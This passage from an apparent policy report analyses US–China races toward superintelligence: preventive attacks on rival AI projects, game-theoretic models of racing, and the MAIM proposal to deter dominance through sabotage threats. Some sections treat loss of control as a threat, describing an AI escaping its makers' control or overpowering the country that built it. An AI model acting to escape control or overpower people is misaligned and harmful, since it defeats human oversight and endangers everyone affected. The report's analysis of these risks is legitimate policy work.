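| Owner | The government | Mostly private companies |
| Copying | Needs uranium or plutonium and large plants | Needs a file and chips to run it |

AGI may have no clear arrival date comparable to the first atomic test. CNAS warns that AGI's emergence could be neither discrete nor observable, which would make it hard for governments to know whether they were in a race, whether they were leading, or whether it had already ended. Gradual progress also gives rivals practice in responding. Katzke and Futerman note that if AI spread through economies as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, the leading state would not necessarily gain a decisive military advantage.

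AI might arrive more gradually than the bomb and still spread through a military more quickly once it was good enough, at least for tasks such as hacking and planning that need no new hardware. The first bombs did not transform the military balance immediately, because the United States still had to manufacture them in large numbers. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* notes that progress in nuclear weapons depended on large-scale manufacturing, whereas information technology can change much faster. A company can put a better model on its existing chips as soon as training finishes, while a bomb design is useless without years of work in factories.

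Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* recounts political scientist Michael Horowitz's comparison of AI to electricity, a general-purpose technology that makes other things work better. Inventing the light bulb gave no country a decisive strategic advantage. Commercial tools also spread because their makers want customers. Chinese companies have released many of their models for anyone to download, and some American firms use them. Atomic bombs were under no such commercial pressure to spread, since the US government did not sell them to fund building more. But people who expect AI to improve itself, which an electricity grid can't do, think the comparison leaves out AI's most important property.

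Private ownership makes it harder to say that a state has a lead. In 1947 Truman controlled every American bomb. A president who wanted to turn a company's model into a national military advantage would have to buy access, get a law passed or take over the company, all of which take time. The company might have foreign investors, staff and data centres, and might prefer to sell the same model abroad. A government that took control would gain the model but could lose some of the researchers and revenue that had produced it. But a government with legal authority over the companies and most of the chips might move fast in an emergency, and a rival would have to plan for that possibility. The rival would have to judge what a foreign government could do with companies that government did not yet control, which is harder than estimating the output of a plutonium plant.

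## Whether a state would attack to stop a rival's AI

A government could go to war over a decisive advantage that its rival would never have gained. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe AI can do, whether or not they are right. Even if nuclear deterrents would survive, a leader who thinks they won't may want to act before a rival finishes its AI. That leader would still have to decide that force would work and that the likely retaliation was worth risking.

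### What leaders would have to believe

RAND's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines whether states might go to war to gain AGI's advantages for themselves or to deny them to their rivals. It considers what would follow politically if rapid progress continued, and does not try to forecast the technology.

Their answer depends on four variables, which Clark quotes in his newsletter, *Import AI 430*. A state is more likely to attack if it expects a large shift in power, if force would be effective, if it would lose little by using force, and if its leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Conflict here includes excessive demands that a stronger rival might make without fighting, so the last variable covers both the bad peace in Fearon's model and the war von Neumann considered certain.

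Suppose a leader thinks a rival's AI project has a 60 per cent chance of making the rival dominant, and that a dominant rival would have an even chance of ruining his country. If he counts that ruin as 100 units of harm, the expected harm from doing nothing is 0.6 × 0.5 × 100 = 30 units. An attack with an even chance of stopping the project would prevent 15 of those units. Suppose the attack would also carry a 10 per cent risk of a nuclear war, which he counts as 200 units, and do 5 units of other damage. It would then cause 0.1 × 200 + 5 = 25 units of expected harm, so he should hold back unless he thinks it is at least 83 per cent likely to work.

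His estimates are alarming, but they don't justify an attack. This helps to explain why Burdette and Demelash judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms after analysing three scenarios for how such pressures might lead to it. A reworked version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion.

According to the study, the risk is highest if leaders expect AGI to quickly bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and expect whoever builds it first to keep the lead. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, a state that is behind has time to catch up and less reason to fear permanent inferiority.

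Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, notes that if leaders who grasp how powerful AI may become are more likely to attack, advisers who explain it to them could make war more likely. He adds that most people would still want to inform leaders, and that the study makes this choice less clearly right than it seems. But leaders kept ignorant would find out anyway once a rival succeeded, and would then have very little time to think. Advisers can also explain how hard it would be to disarm a nuclear power or to stop an AI programme by force, which makes an attack look less attractive.

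### Keeping a monopoly and preventing one

Burdette and Demelash found that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. Many writers on AI races worry about the opposite case, in which the state that is behind attacks the leader.

A state that wants to prevent a monopoly has to attack before anyone has AGI, so it must rely on a forecast of what the technology will do. It may also still hope to win the race or steal the winner's model. A state that already has AGI knows the technology works, and might use its AI to find the rival's laboratories, disable them and limit the retaliation. If this raised the chance of success in the earlier example from 50 to 90 per cent and halved the risk of nuclear war, an attack would prevent 27 units of harm and cause 15.

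A state that attacked to preserve its own AGI monopoly would be closer to von Neumann's position, since the United States already had the atomic bomb. A state that attacked to prevent a rival's monopoly would be more like the Soviet Union if it had bombed Los Alamos in 1944.

The parallel is weaker in one respect, because China already has hundreds of nuclear weapons and Russia has thousands. An AGI monopolist that attacked either country would be more like the United States in the early 1950s, which had to expect some retaliation if it attacked the Soviet Union.

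A monopolist may also not need to attack. If its AI keeps improving faster than its rival's, its lead grows without a war. If its lead is already decisive, the monopolist may be able to stop the rival with threats or economic pressure. The motive for war is strongest when the advantage is large but the rival is catching up. American officials thought the United States was in roughly this position between 1952 and 1954, and Eisenhower still refused to attack.

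### How racing could provoke the state that is behind

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue for worrying about the other kind of attack. They take two assumptions from people who want the United States to race: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman don't defend either assumption, but they argue that anyone who accepts both should expect a race to be extremely dangerous.

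If American officials can see that a Chinese superintelligence would threaten their country's survival, Chinese officials can see the same about an American one. They might then attack data centres and chip factories in the United States before the American superintelligence was finished. Katzke and Futerman call this a "preemptive" attack, but it would be preventive as this report uses the term.

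A full-scale attack would invite the destruction that China wanted to avoid. A limited one, using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or possibly small nuclear weapons, might seem less risky because both governments would want to keep the war from escalating. Having non-nuclear options could therefore make an attack more likely.

Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might race without a serious risk of war, and find fault with each. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have no Chinese project to beat. The United States might hide its progress, but its construction sites, electricity use, supply chains and researchers' movements would be hard to conceal. China might see no need to attack because it thought it could win, but then the race would have to be very close, and the United States would not have the comfortable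 lead that supporters of racing hope to use for safety work.

Better security would not solve the problem either. Preventing Chinese spies from stealing the model would protect the United States' lead, but it would also give China more reason to use force. Moving the project to a few well-guarded sites would make it harder to steal from but easier to destroy.

This argument gives good reason to doubt that a rival would see the danger and do nothing, but weaker reason to think it would choose war. China could instead build its own system, seek an agreement, or accept the risk because it doubted that an attack would succeed. An attack before superintelligence exists would also risk American nuclear retaliation, which a state that cares above all about its survival has to take into account.

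Suppose Chinese leaders think that subjugation and nuclear war would be equally bad. If they put the chance of subjugation at 60 per cent and think an attack would halve it, they could accept up to a 30 per cent risk of nuclear war. If they put the chance at 4 per cent, they could accept at most 2 per cent. The trap is therefore dangerous mainly when leaders are confident that superintelligence is close and would be decisive.

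A rival would also have difficulty timing an attack. Katzke and Futerman think the advantage would have to arrive suddenly, because rivals could otherwise keep pace or intervene. But the more suddenly it arrived, the less warning a rival would get, so China would have to attack on the basis of a forecast, perhaps while the United States was still building data centres it could plausibly call commercial.

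Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, in which states that were losing the race to radically transformative AI regularly ended up in direct military conflict. This is weak evidence about real leaders, since players don't risk their own cities and know that the organisers consider AI important. But it suggests that people who accept that AI would give the winner a decisive advantage find it fairly natural to resort to force.

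### How speed shortens the time to decide

Kreps and colleagues include a chapter in which Miles Brundage argues that the pace of competition is dangerous because companies and countries cut corners on safety and security to stay ahead, and their mistakes become more serious as AI becomes more capable. He expects AI to be able to do most economically valuable work on a computer by 2027. He warns that a state may feel an overwhelming "imperative to strike first" if it believes a rival is close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent.

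An attack to stop a rival's AI would usually be preventive, because the rival would be about to gain the ability to disarm the state rather than about to use it. But fast progress shortens the time between the two. If the rival could use its new ability within days, a government might see little practical difference between waiting for the rival to gain it and waiting to be attacked.

Speed also leaves less time for diplomacy. Suppose a government needs three months to confirm that a rival has made a breakthrough and two months to prepare an attack. If the rival's lead takes two years to become decisive, the government has 19 months to negotiate or look for a defence, but if it takes six months, the government has only one month.

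*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) describes a model by Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe in which a strong state watches a weaker one develop a new weapon but gets only imperfect information about its progress. In the model, the strong state's estimate of how long the work will take predicts preventive war better than whether the weaker state is arming. This makes sense because a government loses little by waiting while the weapon is still years away. The time left is unusually hard to estimate with AI, so a government that planned to wait until the last safe moment could easily miss it, or could attack years too early for fear of missing it.

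Sarah Kreps, writing in the same volume as Brundage, takes nearly the opposite view. She thinks the greater danger is a long period in which nobody knows how capable anyone's AI is, and that a faster and more open race could stabilise relations by giving states shared expectations. But her argument seems to depend more on openness than on speed, since a slow, open race would give both sides the information and the time to use it. And a government that fears losing has strong reasons to hide what it is doing.

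A shift in power could also produce the fear of surprise attack that Schelling described. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments may disagree about which is stronger and both expect to win. One government might enter a crisis without knowing that the other had already broken into its computers. States losing ground might also let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis even if the fear was unjustified.

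*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises on how the US government should respond to the development of an "AGI", which give a little evidence of how American advisers might react. Participants who thought that AGI would give an advantage to whoever had it first wanted a more aggressive response. That need not mean a military attack, but carrying it out would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures, in which officials with doubts get a hearing, as Robert Johnson did over the Chinese bomb in 1964.

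### Why a government might still hold back

Leaders may not believe that AI will be decisive. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world, and President Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" These statements are weak evidence of what either man would risk for AI. Russia has since put far more resources into the war in Ukraine than into AI. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If Chinese leaders regard AI mainly as a useful tool for industry, an American lead gives them reason to compete but little reason to start a war. But they could quickly change their minds if American AI did something frightening, such as disabling a military network they had thought secure.

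A leader who did believe in a decisive advantage would still have to work out what to destroy. If an AI project needs any five of a country's twenty large data centres, an attacker has to disable sixteen to stop it. The victim may also have copies of its models elsewhere, and it will still have most of its researchers. The attack would also give it a stronger motive to continue, as Israel's bombing of Osirak did for Iraq.

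On the other hand, a short delay may be worth more in an AI race than it was against Iraq. Israel already had its own nuclear deterrent in 1981, and its attack gained it only time. A state that is three months behind in AI could take the lead if an attack delayed its rival by six months. But its own data centres would be about as vulnerable as the ones it had attacked, so the rival could retake the lead by attacking them.

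The RAND study recommends making such attacks harder. According to Clark, if AGI depends on enormous amounts of computing power, a country could build dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres so that it did not depend on any small group of sites. This should discourage an attack, much as dispersing bombers did. But it could also make a rival more suspicious, because outsiders would find it harder to see what a hidden or scattered project was doing. In Debs and Monteiro's model, a state may attack on suspicion alone.

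The threat of nuclear retaliation is probably the most important restraint. Israel and the United States bombed nuclear programmes in Iraq, Syria and Iran, none of which had a nuclear weapon. The United States and China, by contrast, could each respond to an attack on its data centres by destroying the attacker's cities. Nuclear weapons don't prevent every attack on a state that has them. In June 2025 Ukraine used drones to destroy Russian bombers at their bases, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But Ukraine was already fighting an invasion and had less to lose than a country at peace.

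Covert sabotage can lower the risk of escalation but not remove it, since the victim may identify the saboteur or blame the wrong country. The proposal for mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) would turn such sabotage into a standing threat.

### When the winner may also lose

The winner of a race to build superintelligence might lose control of it, meaning that people could no longer constrain what the system did. The country that built the first atomic bomb did not have to worry that the bomb would develop its own aims. Rendall and colleagues treat loss of control as the one danger that earlier arms races did not have, and they think it could threaten human survival.

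The danger of losing control of an AI looks worse if the AI could give one country a decisive military advantage, as the case for racing assumes. As Katzke and Futerman argue, an AI able to defeat every other military could presumably also overpower the country that made it. To give a decisive advantage, it would probably have to improve very fast, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. A race would leave even less, because each side would have a reason to move researchers from safety to capability.

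A rival's AI project is dangerous even if the rival has no hostile plans, because the rival might lose control of the AI. In the earlier example, the project had a 60 per cent chance of succeeding, and a rival that became dominant had an even chance of ruining the other country. If a successful project also has a 10 per cent chance of escaping control and doing the same 100 units of harm, the expected harm rises only from 30 units to 33. If the rival is a fairly trusted state with a 5 per cent chance of misusing its dominance, the same risk raises the expected harm from 3 units to 8.7. Loss of control could therefore be the main reason to object to a friendlier state's project, though it adds little to the fear between bitter enemies.

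A state that fears superintelligence itself would gain little by bombing its rival's laboratories and then hurrying to finish its own system. It would still face most of the danger, and it would also be at war. The attack would make more sense as a way to stop everyone from building superintelligence, although the victim might rebuild in secret with even less care.

Whether the risk of disaster deters a government from racing depends on what it expects its rival to do. In an example from *The Manhattan Trap*, the United States estimates a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence if it races, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it races.

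This example leaves out the danger that China attacks first. If racing also brings a 15 per cent chance of an equally bad war, the chance of avoiding both disasters is 0.85 × 0.9, or 76.5 per cent. Racing then carries a 23.5 per cent chance of the worst outcome. Because the original choice was close, this modest risk of preventive attack is enough to make holding back the better option for the United States.

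Winning the race can also harm a country's citizens if a few people control its superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman argue that a company, project leader or security agency with a decisive advantage over foreign armies would also have one over the country's own citizens, which would make a coup much easier. The president or project leader who decides whether to race might therefore gain from the outcome that citizens fear. A model that gives each country a single payoff leaves out this conflict of interest.

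### What the formal models find

Researchers have tried to make these arguments more precise with game theory. Their results differ mainly because they assume different things about how bad it would be to lose.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two equally placed countries that each choose normal or accelerated development. Accelerating takes resources away from risk reduction. In the model, exactly one country builds AGI and gets a positive payoff, A. The other gets a positive payoff, B, from using AGI once it exists.

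As an illustration, suppose A is 100 and B is 20. If both countries make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, it wins 80 per cent of the time. An AGI built in a hurry does D units of expected damage to both countries, whoever builds it. The table shows the payoff to one country, "Us", against a rival.

| Damage D | Neither accelerates | Only we accelerate | Only the rival accelerates | Both accelerate | Outcome |
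|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 68 | 20 | 40 | Both accelerate |
| 40 | 60 | 52 | 4 | 20 | Both accelerate or neither does |
| 150 | 60 | −36 | −84 | −90 | Neither accelerates |

When D is below 30, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by accelerating whatever the rival does, although both would prefer a slower race. Between 30 and 120, each country wants to accelerate only if it expects the other to. Above 120, neither wants to accelerate even if the other does.

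Abraham and colleagues similarly find that countries are likely to accelerate when the benefit of being first exceeds the perceived risk. When the risk is greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. The model assumes that both governments see the same benefits and risks. If they disagree, one optimistic government is enough to start a race. For example, if one thinks D is 20 and the other thinks it is 40, the first accelerates whatever the other does, and the second then accelerates in response.

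The game in *The Manhattan Trap* belongs in the middle row because each state prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do so. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state therefore does better on average by holding back whenever the chance that its rival also holds back is above one in nine.

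They infer that states could cooperate even if they checked on each other very imperfectly. But this follows from payoffs in their game that make being beaten only slightly worse than racing. In their own example with a 10 per cent risk of losing control, the United States should hold back only if it thinks there is less than a 10 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence. Both are trust dilemmas, but the example requires over 90 per cent confidence in China's restraint, compared with 11 per cent in the game.

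*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also starts with a one-off prisoner's dilemma, but lets the United States and China sabotage each other. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, yet in equilibrium both choose sabotage. Root then adds destabilising "wonder weapons", repeated play and preemptive strikes, and finds that each makes the competition worse. The result for repeated play is surprising, because it usually helps players cooperate by letting them punish cheating in later rounds. A likely explanation is that a breakthrough could end the contest, and a state that expects to win outright has little reason to fear that punishment.

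Root's last version adds risks that build up over time for both countries, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous AI, and AI that does not do what its makers intend. These risks make cooperation possible, which agrees with the effect of raising D in the table.

Emery-Xu and colleagues treat safety as a matter of degree. Each state chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that it avoids a disaster if it wins. Safety reduces its performance in the race by the same amount. Winning safely is worth 1 and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A safe victory by the rival is worth 1 − η, where η measures the enmity between them. A state's expected payoff is

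s × (its chance of winning) + (1 − η) × (the rival's s) × (the rival's chance of winning).

The danger depends heavily on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of victory. If two equally capable states both choose a safety level of 0.9, and η is 0.5, each has an expected payoff of 0.675. If one cuts its safety to 0.8 in an indecisive race, its chance of winning might rise only to 52 per cent and its payoff would fall to about 0.63, so it does better to keep its safety at 0.9. In a more decisive race, the same cut might raise its chance of winning to 73 per cent and its payoff to about 0.71. It therefore cuts safety, and its rival has the same reason to do so.

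Knowing a rival's capabilities can make a race safer or more dangerous. A state that discovers it is far behind may stop trying so hard, which lets both sides be more careful, but two states that discover they are close may cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of both sides' capabilities reduces the risk compared with each knowing only its own, except in highly decisive races. American scientists on the Manhattan Project, who lacked such knowledge, hurried partly because they feared a German bomb. Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing had he known that Germany would fail.

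Debs and Monteiro's model suggests that better intelligence would prevent attacks on rivals that were not arming, but in a close and decisive AI race, the same information might make both sides less careful.

| Model | What each state chooses | Can it attack? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | Normal or accelerated development | No | Racing is likely unless the risks outweigh the benefit of being first |
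| *The Manhattan Trap* | Restraint or racing | No, but the danger of war makes racing less attractive | Both restraint and racing are stable |
| Root | Cooperation or sabotage at first | Yes, in later versions | Mutual sabotage, unless shared risks grow large enough |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | How much to spend on safety | No | Decisive races are usually more dangerous |

Most of these models can show why states would race but not when they would attack. That decision depends heavily on B, the payoff for coming second. A government that expects to share in the benefits of a rival's AI has little reason to attack, even if it is sure to lose the race. In the illustration with D at 20, a country certain to lose gets 20 − 20 = 0. If an attack would restore an even race, worth 40, and nuclear war is worth −1,000, attacking is worthwhile only if the risk of nuclear war is below about 4 per cent.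 If losing means subjugation, so that B is −500 instead of 20, certain defeat is worth −520 and an even race −220, and attacking is worthwhile at any risk below about 38 per cent.

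## Sabotage threats as a deterrent between AI powers

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the AI data company Scale AI. They accepted that a state might attack to stop a rival's AI, and they thought this threat could act as a deterrent. If every government expects its rivals to sabotage any attempt to dominate them through AI, perhaps none will try. They called this condition mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

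### What the proposal says

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to deter bids for dominance, meaning AI projects that could leave every other state at the owner's mercy. Their main example is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people and each generation builds the next. Consumer services and research in which AI only assists people are not meant to be targets.

The threat is to disable such a project before it succeeds. The measures range from covert interference to open cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centres, which the paper describes as a last resort. If those fail, the attacker might threaten things unrelated to AI.

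*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that states are already close to mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), whether or not anyone adopts it as a policy. States have a motive to intervene if they fear that a rival will dominate them or lose control of its AI. They also have the means, according to Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to the proposal's critics. Leading AI projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Most laboratories have poor security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Hendrycks and Schmidt made a slightly weaker claim in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, that they expected MAIM to become the default as nations recognised the possibility.

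The proposal forecasts that states will threaten sabotage and recommends ways to make those threats less dangerous. Governments would say in advance how they would escalate, so that a rival can back down after a small attack. They would build data centres far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people, and let inspectors check what the computers are doing. They would also avoid hardening AI projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that states will start with their own spying and threats and later move to agreements they can verify.

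### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

The name copies mutual assured destruction (MAD), the situation in which each of two nuclear powers can devastate the other even after suffering a first strike. The two kinds of deterrence work quite differently.

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Act to deter | A nuclear attack | A project that could bring dominance |
| Threatened response | Retaliation after the attack | Sabotage before the project succeeds |
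| What must stay in place | Weapons that can survive an attack | AI projects that an attack can stop |
| Main source of warning | Radar and satellites that detect missiles | Spies, satellites and perhaps inspectors |

Under MAIM, a state may have to attack a country that has attacked no one, whereas MAD lets a state leave its weapons unused as long as nobody attacks it. Michael Mazarr of RAND says in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM inverts the logic of MAD, which rested on neither side being able to carry out a successful first strike.

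Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the structures differ. They call MAIM "AI preemption", although such action would be preventive, and compare it with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison, published in September 2025, is discouraging because a larger war has since followed the American strikes of that June, and because Iran, unlike China or Russia, had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

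In their view, MAIM only has to last for some years, until states can move to a more stable arrangement. That is a lower standard than MAD has met, but AI would be changing fastest during those years.

For the threat to deter anyone, states must be able to detect a dangerous project in time and agree roughly on what counts as one. An attack must also have a good chance of stopping the project, and the attacker must be willing to risk the victim's response.

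### Detecting a project in time

Foreign governments can count chips and data centres, but these are only part of what drives AI progress. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data may matter as much and are much harder to see from outside. He cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which said better algorithms helped it build its R1 model for considerably less than leading American models cost. The model's release in January 2025 surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations.

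This is good evidence that intelligence agencies can misjudge a rival's efficiency, but weaker evidence that they would miss a superintelligence, because R1 did not put China ahead and DeepSeek published it.

A government can also mistake a harmless project for a threat. Arnold imagines American officials noticing that China is stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service and concluding that it is racing to superintelligence. Since real bids for dominance would presumably be rare, even good intelligence could produce mostly false alarms. If 5 of 100 large projects are real bids, and an agency identifies 90 per cent of them but also raises the alarm over 10 per cent of the harmless ones, it will flag an average of 4.5 real bids and 9.5 harmless projects. About two thirds of its alarms will therefore be false. As with radar warnings, the agency could reduce its false alarms only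 by missing more of the real bids.

When the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, American and British aircraft collected radioactive debris, but some senior officials still doubted that the American monopoly had ended. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* argues that the first superintelligence will probably leave no comparable trace, and that even its builders may recognise it only gradually.

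The argument for MAIM also depends on AI advancing fast enough to create a dangerous lead but slowly enough for others to notice. If a laboratory could get from a breakthrough to superintelligence in days, its rivals would have almost no time to find out and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put this period at months to years. Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a very slow advance would also undermine the argument, because a rival could keep up and would have nothing to fear.

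The United States and China may not be able to monitor each other's AI work equally well. Arnold thinks Chinese agencies have the easier job, since American laboratories have weak security and China's government can watch its own citizens more closely. The models that Chinese companies publish give foreign observers only partial information. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which calls this kind of arrangement a "Threat of Sabotage" regime, argues that it would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and had enough ability to sabotage it. A side that could not see its rival's work would have no usable threat.

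Spying can cause trouble because a laboratory that catches a foreign agent cannot easily tell whether he came to check its progress or to steal the model. Fear of sabotage gives a government a reason to hide its work or spread false information about how far behind it is.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that the threat of sabotage gives states a reason to accept inspections. David Abecassis finds this circular in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A state that wants inspections because it can't see a rival's progress can't credibly threaten to attack once the rival reaches a certain level. It could use a different threat to demand inspections, but the rival would probably treat that as blackmail. The reasoning is not entirely circular, because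 governments can see large data centres from above and could make demands about those.

### Agreeing on what counts as dangerous

Hendrycks has suggested that states could draw a red line at thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. Abecassis objects that this is about the latest point at which anyone could react. He also thinks a state could approach the line in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. AI already does part of the work in AI research, and its share may grow without any obvious jump.

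Suppose the share of research that a country's AI does without people rises by 3 percentage points a month, and foreign agencies can estimate it to within 15 points. Their estimate of when the share crosses a given line could then be up to five months early or late. If superintelligence would follow within six months of the crossing, the agencies might have only one month left by the time they were confident that the line had been crossed.

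The share would be hard to estimate even from inside the company. Abecassis adds that developers can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and that they often make a finished model much more capable with further training or better tools. A model built to write software may also turn out to be good at AI research, so a rival would not learn much from knowing its purpose.

He would move the red line back to the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of many chips in data centres. These are easier to monitor, and stopping them would leave a larger margin for error. But stopping them would also prevent advanced AI altogether, including its peaceful uses. Governments would have to give up far more to comply, so they would be less likely to accept the red line.

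Hendrycks and Khoja think critics exaggerate the need for a precise line. The United States has not said exactly how destructive a cyberattack on its infrastructure would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and rivals still seem unwilling to test the limit. Courts enforce laws that require people to behave "reasonably" without defining the word in advance. States could start with a vague line and clarify it through talks, or through small attacks that signal they think the other side has crossed it.

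A vague red line is probably less of a problem when the forbidden act is unmistakable. People may disagree about how long a blackout has to last before it justifies a war, but everyone will know that the power is off. But two governments could agree on the wording of a red line for automated research and sincerely disagree about whether anyone had crossed it. A state that waited to settle the disagreement might wait too long. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues have pointed out that a rival that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could use it to prevent the attack.

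### Whether sabotage would stop the project

Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, which makes an act likely to fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens harm in return even if the act succeeds. Sabotage of an AI project is a threat of denial. Abecassis doubts that it would be effective enough to deter, because developers watch their training runs closely and can go back to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm used against Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached.

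In war games that Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the projects but never halted them. If each side lost two months of progress in every six to sabotage, a project that needed two years of work would take three. That might give researchers more time to make AI safe, but both countries would still be in the race. Abecassis admits that the sample is small, and the results also depend on how well the organisers guessed the effects of sabotage.

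Physical attacks might do more. Iranian missiles have hit Amazon data centres and disabled some American military computing, according to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*. But stopping a national project with many sites is harder than interrupting a service. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

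Dispersed computing would weaken the threat further. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Delaney argue that a state could train AI across many smaller sites, hide some of its data centres or put them underground. The largest projects still depend on big concentrations of chips, partly because chips that work together have to exchange data very quickly. Hendrycks and Khoja add that protecting everything would take time and money that a country could otherwise spend on getting ahead. If so, the threat alone could slow a project.

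Better algorithms also weaken the threat, because they reduce the number of chips needed for a given result. Suppose a model takes 100,000 chips to train today, and better algorithms cut that number by two thirds each year. After three years, training the same model would take fewer than 4,000 chips, which a government could hide fairly easily. The leading project would still want as many chips as it could get, because more chips would let it train a stronger model and run more copies of it. Sabotage may therefore remain useful for slowing the leader long after it can no longer reliably stop anyone from reaching a fixed level of AI. How much this matters depends on whether that fixed level is enough to start an intelligence recursion.

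A defender of the proposal, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, suggested that states might agree to keep their computing centralised so that each could still stop the other. The commenter also argued that stealing a model could serve the same purpose as sabotage, since it reduces the leader's advantage. But theft does not reduce the danger that the model will escape control, and it gives a second government the model.

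Keeping projects open to attack has a further drawback, because security weak enough to let a foreign government interfere with a laboratory may also let in criminals and terrorists. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, so their strategy needs laboratories that can keep out small groups but not powerful states. If projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only missiles would be left to deter them, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that this would be dangerously unstable.

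The threat of sabotage may not deter a state even if sabotage usually works. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), which three RAND researchers published within days of the proposal, raised this objection. A state loses its AI programme whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and suffers a successful attack, so it might as well continue and hope that the attack fails.

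The threat of sabotage alone can fail to deter a state if the project costs little compared with the value of success. Suppose a state values success at 100 and failure at 0, and the project costs 10. If sabotage has an 80 per cent chance of stopping the project, going ahead is still worth 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10. Sabotage would have to work more than 90 per cent of the time to deter the state. If going ahead also carries a 10 per cent risk of a war that the state values at −200, the expected value of going ahead falls to −10, and the state should hold back.

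But the state may expect its rival to build superintelligence if it holds back. If it counts a rival's victory as −100, holding back is worth −100 and going ahead is worth 20 − 80 − 10 − 20 = −90, so it will go ahead. The threat works much better if the state making it also gives up its own bid for dominance, as the word "mutual" in the name implies.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to continue, because threats tied to the most dangerous methods could push it towards safer ones. They add that if the state protected its project, ignored small attacks and refused inspections, others would know that its intentions were hostile and could consider "sober next steps". But a government that only feared being dominated would also protect its data centres from a rival that kept attacking them, so this behaviour would not show that it wanted to dominate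 others.

### Risking the victim's response

Fear of retaliation may deter the saboteur as well. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might choose to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja use the same American threat to show that vague warnings can deter. If it works as well as they think, it should make China reluctant to sabotage an American AI project.

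The United States could strengthen this effect by threatening severe retaliation, protecting its data centres and hiding its progress. Wildeford and Delaney call that strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without well-understood limits. China might not believe the threat, or might attack early because it expected to lose the chance later.

Rehman and his colleagues describe the threat of sabotage as unilateral and coercive. They warn that states would watch each other's AI with near-paranoia and could end up in "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the coercion begins with the state that seeks total dominance, and that stopping that state is self-defence. They accept that most people don't yet see building superintelligence as an act of war. But they point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930, and they expect opinion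 to change as governments understand the danger.

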